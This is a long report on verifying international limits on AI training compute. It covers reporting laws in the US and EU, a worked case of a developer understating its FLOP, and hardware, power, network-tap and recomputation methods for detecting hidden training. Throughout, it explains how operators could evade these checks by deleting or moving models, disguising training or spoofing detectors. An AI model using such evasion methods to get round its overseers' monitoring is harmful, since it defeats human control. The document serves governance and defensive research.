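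Naming the site late helps only if the inspectors could plausibly be going to several places. It would be useful in a country with dozens of declared data centres but would add almost nothing for a developer with a single huge one. Chips are also much smaller than missiles, so a freeze would have to cover every van. Even then, somebody could carry out a few chips in a backpack, although removing 1,400 that way would be difficult.

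Freezing what the computers do is much harder. Removing a warhead from a missile takes a crew, equipment and several hours, but an operator can stop a forbidden training run and switch the same chips to answering customers' questions within minutes. The operator can also send the model to another site or delete it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could transmit in under three minutes. Deleting it would be faster still. All of this could happen in the hour between the naming of the site and the freeze, without any vehicle leaving the building.

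A missile base loses little if its spare missiles stay put for a day, but a data centre sells its computing time, so making the operator halt everything would be expensive. If 100,000 chips earn $2 an hour each, stopping them for the 23 hours before inspectors arrive costs $4.6 million, and customers lose their service. Shutting the machines down would also erase their working memory, which might contain evidence. If the computers keep running, they continually overwrite temporary files and send out answers, so inspectors would struggle to distinguish the destruction of evidence from ordinary work. A more practical rule would freeze only saved models and activity logs, provided the operator was already required to keep them.

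Such a rule would also be harder to police from outside. An American satellite might photograph a missile leaving a Russian base during a freeze, but satellites cannot detect file deletions. Until the inspectors arrived, they would have to trust the operator or rely on equipment they had already installed in the data centre.

New START did not need such equipment because it limited the weapons each side had at the time. A cap on the number of chips would work the same way. A limit on training also covers what the chips did weeks or months earlier, and a freeze that begins after inspectors land cannot restore records the operator has already erased.

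## Compute reporting laws in the United States and the European Union

From early 2024 until January 2025, the United States required AI developers to report compute. Since August 2025, the European Union (EU) has required developers to send reports on the largest models to the European Commission, the EU's executive. No treaty imposed either duty. Both laws use the first step of the arms-control sequence, a declaration with a due date, but provide for very little inspection.

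### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing powerful models had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, but not what it was used for.

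Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if it had a peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second, stood in a single data centre and had internal links faster than 100 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s have that capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about a month. The company with 10,000 chips in the earlier examples would have had no cluster to report. An owner with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would also have had none to report, even though their combined capacity exceeded the threshold.

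On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A developer the department did not know about would not have received one.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their chips. The rule would have given the government a second record of the same training run, from a company with less reason to lie about it, but it would not have covered American customers.

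### The proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to replace the survey with quarterly reports, due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered training runs and cluster purchases under way or planned for the following six months. After receiving a report, the department would send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify an answer.

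Because of the six-month forecast, companies would have declared most large runs before starting them. But a company that decided on 20 April to start a seven-week run could have finished it by mid-June, a month before its next report was due. The rule for chemical plants is stricter, since states must declare any activity added to their forecasts at least five days before it starts.

A company that had reported once would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to declare. This is useful because a false statement is easier to punish than silence. The requirement did not cover companies that had never reported, however, so the proposal did little to make reporting complete.

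Commerce also tightened some definitions. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which stopped developers from halving their totals by counting the pair as one. It dropped the condition that a cluster had to be in a single data centre, but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on the reports.

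The government could have checked these reports on site because the order and the proposal were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it inspect records, premises and property and take sworn testimony. Anyone who deliberately refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. But Commerce did not propose a programme of visits or a notice period. It wanted the reports mainly to learn whether the defence industry could obtain safe and reliable models, and for that purpose it could largely rely on companies to answer honestly.

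### Federal law since 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Commerce had not yet finalized its proposal. On 23 January, Trump signed another order, reproduced by CounselStack, directing agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

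Apart from export controls on chips, no general federal duty to report clusters or training compute appears to have replaced it. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a classified benchmark determines which models are covered, and developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls the new order broader than the 2023 order but notes that the earlier one compelled developers to act.

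In the summer of 2026, Congress was considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says the bill would require developers to send Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of advanced models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties cover risks and incidents, so even if the bill passed, the government might not learn how many chips a developer has. Commerce could probably get that information sooner through another mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, which is still in force.

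### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Developers allocate chips to a large run well in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

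The EU places duties on companies that put models on its market, wherever they trained them, but it does not require an inventory of AI chips. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) retains an exemption for research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. A developer that uses a model only inside its own laboratories may therefore never have to notify anyone. A treaty limiting training would have to cover such models, because they could be as capable as those on sale.

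The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can work from its chips' speed and running time, using the formula near the start. Or it can estimate the arithmetic from the design of the model. For a standard dense model, this is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The total must include fine-tuning and most of the compute spent on generating artificial training data, as well as the main run.

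The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 per cent of the estimate. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission would have trouble proving that a developer this close to the threshold had lied.

### Requests for documents and access to models

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

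Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information, including the technical file that the developer must keep, which records training compute and training time. If the reply is inadequate, or the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that evaluators can demand access through an online interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can ultimately order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

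Neither article lets officials enter a data centre or sets a notice period in hours or days. The Commission sets a deadline in each request and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This process is reasonable for discussing safety tests, but it gives a dishonest developer plenty of time to alter its records.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports, although Christoph gives 1 per cent for those breaches. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

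### When officials can enter premises

The EU created a power of entry in July 2026, but for a different purpose. The amendment published on EUR-Lex added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, enter a company's business premises in the EU. Officials can copy data, question staff, and seal rooms and records. They can also order a company to keep the data they need to judge whether it has complied.

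These powers are stronger in some respects than those of arms inspectors. Article 75a builds on the EU's general market-surveillance law, which allows unannounced inspections, whereas under New START the host had up to 24 hours after learning which site the inspectors had chosen. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, using the police if necessary. Some countries require a court's approval for entry (*Article 75a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but the office may obtain it beforehand as a precaution.

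The office can use Article 75a only to supervise certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. These include systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The duty to report training compute applies to the model, and the amendment did not change the articles the Commission uses to enforce that duty. Officials therefore cannot use Article 75a just to count the chips behind a notification.

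Commission officials might come across training records while investigating the same company's chatbot. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation". The same regulation contains the rules on models, so the Commission could argue that it may use the records to enforce them, though a court might have to decide. Officials could not enter a data centre outside the EU. The article also covers only the premises of the company under investigation, which probably excludes a cloud provider's building where the investigated company rents chips.

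### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers over model developers in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mondaq's date of 29 August therefore appears to be wrong.

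Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One dealt with safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

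Neither group appears to have focused on training compute. The Commission was responding mainly to incidents in which AI models had attacked other companies' computers, and to worries about copyright. On 11 October, Arab48 (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

The Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Testing could show that a model is more capable than its developer admits, but not how much compute the developer used. The Commission also has few people for this work. Its AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and those 40 have much more to do than check FLOP figures.

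### State laws and the White House accord

Some US states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

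In both states, compute helps determine which companies the law covers, but developers need not report the FLOP total for each run or list their chips. A company that wrongly puts itself below the threshold may not report at all. Illinois has chosen to require audits, which could let someone outside the company see its records, but an auditor checking whether a developer follows its safety procedures has no particular reason to add up chip-hours.

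On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The only thing they said they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that abandoned its audits would break no law.

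### A developer halves its FLOP figure

Suppose a company trains a model for the European market on 10,000 rented H100s. The chips run for 52 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, so training takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. To avoid the extra duties, the company claims that the chips reached only 20 per cent of peak, which gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The company settles its plans on 1 March and trains from 1 April to 22 May. The notification is due by 15 March, but it sends nothing. The Commission doesn't notice, because it has no list of large clusters or planned runs to compare notifications against. If the Commission later became suspicious, it could look for evidence in four places.

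| Evidence | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Developer | The false total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Bill for the chips | Developer and cloud company | 12.5 million chip-hours, which fits both totals |
| Logs of chip performance | Developer, perhaps also the cloud company | 40 per cent of peak, unless someone has altered them |
| The model | Developer | 200 billion parameters, but not how many tokens it was trained on |

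The Commission's second method of estimation could help expose the false total. If the model has 200 billion parameters and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which contradicts the technical file. To make the false total fit, the company would also have to claim that it used only 7.5 trillion tokens, and keep that claim consistent with its public summary of training data and anything its researchers publish.

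The cloud company might be able to see how heavily its chips were used, but it has no general duty to report this to the Commission. An employee could reveal the true figure at any time. Otherwise, suspicion would probably begin after the model's release, when outsiders could see how capable it was. A business that builds products on the model can file a complaint, and the scientific panel can issue a warning.

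If the company releases the model on 1 September, and the Commission asks for documents on 1 October and allows a month, the reply arrives on 1 November, seven and a half months after the notification was due. The company would have had all that time to alter the logs, and it may repeat the lie in its reply.

Falsely reporting a figure below 10^25 would be of little use to the largest developers, because their new models need so much compute that nobody would believe it. A smaller company near the threshold would be more tempted to lie. The largest developers would have more reason to lie if a treaty capped training compute at a much higher level.

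In the United States, the run falls below every threshold described above. With ten times as many chips, it would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company could get below the American thresholds by reporting half that figure. Under the 2023 order, Commerce would probably have had a separate report of the cluster, which was about the minimum size that had to be reported. Commerce could have asked what the 100,000 chips had been doing for 52 days, although the company might have answered that they were serving customers. The federal government no longer collects cluster reports.

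In 2024 Belfield proposed that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised reports of how customers use the chips, and that regulators might eventually inspect the sites to check the reports. This would expose a developer that left a run out of its compute report. But a developer that claimed half its chips' actual speed could still report the correct number of chip-hours, so the usage reports would also have to include measurements of the chips' speed.

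## Inspecting a declared data centre

The American and European reporting laws did not set up inspections of data centres to check compute reports. Suppose a treaty did. A company has declared a site with 100,000 H100 chips and reported that it used them for the last three months to answer customers' questions. Inspectors arrive to find out whether the company also used the chips to train a model for some of that time.

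### What lasts and what the operator can erase

The hardware would be the easiest part for inspectors to check. Chipmakers often burn a serial number into each chip, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that reading it confirms that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. At 50 servers a day, the crew in the earlier examples would need 250 days to empty this site.

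Evidence of what the chips did is much easier to remove. The times below are rough.

| Evidence | Time the owner needs to change it | What it shows about past use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | Months, for the whole site | Only the most compute the site could have supplied |
| Cables and switches | Days or weeks | Whether the chips could have worked together on one large model |
| Electricity and purchase records | Out of its reach, if the utility or supplier keeps copies | How busy the site was and what it bought |
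| Running jobs | Minutes | Nothing about earlier jobs |
| Stored models and ordinary logs | Seconds or minutes | Which runs took place, if the files survive and are genuine |

Wiring may be the most informative lasting evidence. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip used to answer questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring a site in groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group but outside links too slow for training. If cameras showed that nobody had changed the cables, inspectors could largely rule out a big training run without seeing any code. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. If a site is wired for training, though, inspectors can learn from the cables only that a run was possible.

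Electricity bills are limited evidence of how much computing a data centre has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A high bill could therefore come from a lot of efficient computing or a little inefficient computing.

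According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), physically inspecting a single server can still yield evidence of a much larger operation. An operator who expects visits will try to prevent this by deleting records or disguising forbidden training as permitted work.

### Runs that fit between two reports

An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at half that speed perform 10^20 FLOP a second. Dividing the size of a run in FLOP by that rate gives its length in seconds.

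| Training run | Length | Share of a three-month period |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 0.13 per cent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 1.3 per cent |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 58 days | 63 per cent |

This is arithmetic, and nobody has timed such runs. Real ones lose time to faults, and 16-bit arithmetic would roughly double the figures.

Even the largest run could start the day after one quarterly declaration and end a month before the next. A data centre could complete the 28-hour run twice in the 60 hours that New START allowed between notice and access, and four times in the 120 hours allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

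More frequent visits would not help much. To have an even chance of arriving during the 28-hour run, inspectors would need to make about 54 visits a quarter, at random times and without notice. With an hour's notice, the operator could stop the run before the inspectors reached the chips. Inspectors therefore need evidence that was recorded before the visit and cannot be changed afterwards, like the mailbox declarations at nuclear fuel plants.

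### Weight snapshots

Shavit proposed that the chips themselves should record evidence. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights and updates them after every training step. At random times that the operator cannot predict, the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would briefly freeze the chip, copy its part of the weights into the owner's storage and compute a hash of the copy. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that only it can write to, or send it straight to a server that the inspectors trust.

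The owner would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and full copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The two sides would test the transcript on a small computing cluster that both trust, with no outside connection, so the inspectors would learn whether the run broke the rules without seeing the data.

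Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. If a run uses every chip for t days, the share of chips holding a snapshot from it is

q = 1 − e^(−t/10)

and for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors must check

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q)

chips. For the 2.8-hour run, this comes to about 200 of the 100,000 chips. For the 28-hour run it is 20, and for the 58-day run a single chip would almost certainly do. A snapshot from before the run passed the legal limit incriminates nobody, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

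These are small numbers of chips, and inspectors could come weeks later. Shavit estimated that, with ten million chips worldwide, about 232 inspectors could have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The snapshots could slow large clusters. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one chip would freeze every 8.6 seconds. If each freeze took a second and the other chips had to wait, training would lose about 12 per cent of its time. Shavit acknowledges that the pauses could be expensive and wants to take only as many snapshots as are needed to catch a large run.

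The scheme also assumes that the firmware can be trusted. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, though usually not without damage that inspectors would see. An owner with several days' notice might still find a way to replace or disguise damaged chips. The firmware must also distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do this.

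The hardest problem is a forged transcript. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method of checking training records. The forger also knows the true history of the run and may use more compute on the forgery than the run took. Shavit suggests making the owner commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the snapshots will capture. This is harder with reinforcement learning because the model produces training data during the run.

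Shavit proposed a design but reported no trial of it, and nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme since. Work continues on parts of it. For example, *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure for checking that a finished model belongs to a given transcript and that the recorded updates follow the declared method.

### Tamper-evident records and power sensors

Another way to protect records is to put a separate device beside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that would issue receipts for the data a chip processed and the result it produced. A sealed enclosure could disable the chip if anyone opened it. The paper leaves open how to stop an owner from disguising extra computation as training data.

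Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in 2026 that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's activity, and monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine, did not yet exist. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart had thought that engineers could design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A sensor on the power cable does not rely on the chip's own electronics. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into one NVIDIA H200 chip and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised training in four ways, an improved detector still caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached about 98 per cent using the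 chip's activity counters, but their detection rate fell to 43 per cent against the hardest disguise. An operator might also falsify those counters.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU doing only the declared work, and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

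Those are very good results for one chip running a small model, but a large site would need a much lower rate of false alarms. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Kimpson also found that an operator could spoil the method by training during the initial recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one type of secret training, and the detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to verify what the chip was doing during those recordings.

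A meter for the whole building would be cheaper to install. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes their power use fluctuate. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. All the power readings came from simulations, so the method still needs a trial at a real site.

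### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a data centre's traffic with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors would receive only its hashes.

If an operator sent a two-terabyte model out of the building before a freeze, the tap would have recorded two terabytes of traffic that no declared work explained. If the model stayed inside, the tap could detect it only when the operator later moved it out or sent out its output.

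The design assumes that guards and sensors prevent any other connection, such as a hidden radio link. To stop the operator from hiding messages in packet timing or unused parts of packet headers, the device changes the timing and rewrites the headers. To protect the operator's secrets, a glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

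Nobody has yet built the complete device. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months with relatively cheap parts. A full-scale system would also need to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement allowed inspectors to ask about it.

### Recomputing random samples

A tap proves that certain data passed through a cable, but the operator could have declared a false explanation for that data. Recomputation tests the explanation by running part of the declared work again. For inference, the checker runs the same model on the same input and compares the outputs. For training, the checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats a few steps with the recorded data and compares the result with what the operator saved.

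Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. It may not give the same model, because computers round their results and tiny differences build up. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that two honest runs from different random starting points produce different models, both valid. A few steps from a fixed starting point are much easier to reproduce.

Inspectors would again sample by chip-hours rather than by job. Suppose the company lists its forbidden run as inference, and recomputation always reveals the false label. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the run in one quarter, inspectors would need three checks if it lasted 58 days, about 235 if it lasted 28 hours and about 2,360 if it lasted 2.8 hours. These numbers depend on the run's share of all chip time, so a site ten times as large would need the same number of checks if that share were unchanged.

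For inference, recomputation already works well in tests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a checker can reproduce outputs exactly on NVIDIA hardware if the operator records details such as the chip type, the exact weights and the number of requests processed together. The exception is software that lets parts of a chip add numbers in whatever order they finish. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many more details to record and notes that the outputs may still not match exactly.

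Training is harder to check. The tests in *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly reproduced stretches of fine-tuning for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of chip and the same software. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that replaying training on different hardware produced small errors, which grew over longer stretches. A checker can allow for such errors, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that a cheat may be able to exploit a generous allowance, while exact replay is difficult in training software built for speed. None of these tests involved a run on 100,000 chips.

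The two sides also need a place to do the checking. Scher and Thiergart call a computing cluster that rival governments both trust "a tall order" because it would handle one side's most valuable models and produce the evidence the other side relies on.

### Accounting for all the chip time

Recomputation can show that the declared jobs are genuine, but the chips may also have run undeclared jobs. A register of every chip's activity would show how many chip-hours remain unexplained.

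In one quarter, 100,000 chips supply about 219 million chip-hours. The 58-day run would use 139 million of them, which would be very hard to hide in the register. The 28-hour run would use only 2.8 million, so the accounts would have to be accurate to about 1 per cent to rule it out.

That accuracy is hard to achieve because the owner can understate its chips' speed. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with power meter readings, but they list as an open problem how to estimate a job's expected efficiency and power draw.

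Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much computation could be hidden from a power meter on A100 chips, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, the meter's readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure exceeds 100 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. A cheating schedule they derived from their measurements would hide at least 41 per cent. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, the worst-case limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

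If the same percentages applied to the H100s, 41 per cent of peak capacity over a quarter would be enough for the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. At 5.9 per cent, about 9 × 10^25 FLOP could remain hidden. Power readings combined with recomputation might therefore rule out the largest run in the table, but not the other two.

Inspectors could also try to leave no memory free for hidden jobs by filling a machine's unused memory with random data, then demanding pieces of it so quickly that the machine could not fetch them from anywhere else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) found in tests that timing and memory probes respond to other work on a chip, but it did not aim to design an enforcement system.

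### A system for governments that do not trust each other

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines several of these methods into a system for the United States and China. The working draft assumes that the inspected government and all its companies may collude to cheat, and that the inspecting government wants to steal their models. The system is meant to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, and to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

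Taps would record hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. Both governments would store the hashes, and the operator would keep the data and a list explaining it. The inspecting government would later choose some hashes at random. The operator would put the matching data into a sealed computing room inside its own data centre, so nothing confidential would have to leave the site.

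The room would contain at least three separate small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each would rebuild the data, rerun the work and check it against the rules. The room would release a result only if the clusters agreed, and this would normally be little more than confirmation that the selected hashes had passed. Missing data would count as a failure. If the rerun gave a different answer, or the clusters disagreed, the two governments would have to investigate.

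With this arrangement, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both governments must trust only simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters, which either side can examine under a microscope. Cankaya thinks it is practically impossible to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaw, and notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

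The system does not have to stop every leak. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit secret transmissions to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending the two-terabyte model out of the building would take about 500 years. But if a token takes 16 bits, the same leak could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, so a hidden model could still send short answers.

Cryptographic proofs could replace the sealed room if they become efficient enough. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model or the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.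 Proofs are getting faster, and *Sable* (2026) reports 106 seconds for a 64-layer model and 4,096 tokens. These proofs cover inference, but *OVIG* describes proofs for large-scale training as still too computationally demanding for routine use.

The full system remains a proposal. The engineering firm Amodo Design is working on taps, recomputation and memory tests, but Free Times reports that the US government considers verification technology too immature for a treaty.

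### Objections to the low-trust system

One reader of the draft objected that exact recomputation would require all software in a data centre to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. The reader argued that this would slow down honest companies too, and encourage them to move important work to chips outside the system. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

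The published tests support that compromise. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready. That would be a serious limitation for a treaty that restricts training, because an audit can show what a model can do but may not reveal how much compute went into it. Monitoring training also requires either a tap boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it.

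A second objection is that the system could raise false alarms. Rerunning a job exactly would not establish whether its purpose was allowed, so Cankaya proposes that AI inspectors judge this. If they often accused honest users, a cheating government could dismiss a correct accusation as another error. Cankaya acknowledges this and says the two sides would need to agree on a procedure for telling faults from cheating, but leaves its design open. This looks like the more serious objection, because better hardware cannot show what a government intended.

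Other readers asked about training spread over several data centres, which would send enormous amounts of data between sites. Cankaya suggests sampling the links between sites at random, and expects very large clusters to make such training unnecessary. A government trying to evade the system might still train this way.

Another reader pointed out that none of this works if a government can build data centres that the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed, but left chip tracking out of the proposal, treating it as more a political problem than a technical one.

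## Finding an undeclared data centre

Short notice only helps if inspectors know where to go. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol both let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but someone has to identify the site first. Syria kept bombs hidden for more than twelve years under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the treaty allowed inspections anywhere in the country.

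Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier look for both hidden data centres and large scattered collections of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this search will be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

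Analysts can search satellite images for undeclared data centres without permission from the country concerned. They look mainly for cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be as small as 2,000 square metres, yet it normally needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building this small with so much cooling equipment is unusual. Smaller sites are much less distinctive, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

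| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

The paper puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. That figure comes from one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four buildings are too few to establish a lower limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures, but a government can refuse to let them fly over.

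Even a good classifier could wrongly flag many buildings. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, one of them a hidden data centre, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Inspectors would have about 1,000 addresses to visit. Visiting them all would take almost four months at nearly nine inspections a day, the pace of the UN teams in Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

Analysts can also detect very large sites by their heat and power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, compares the power use of a data centre containing hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. The transmission lines for such a site are visible even in public satellite images. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar amounts of power, so analysts would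 have to rule them out.

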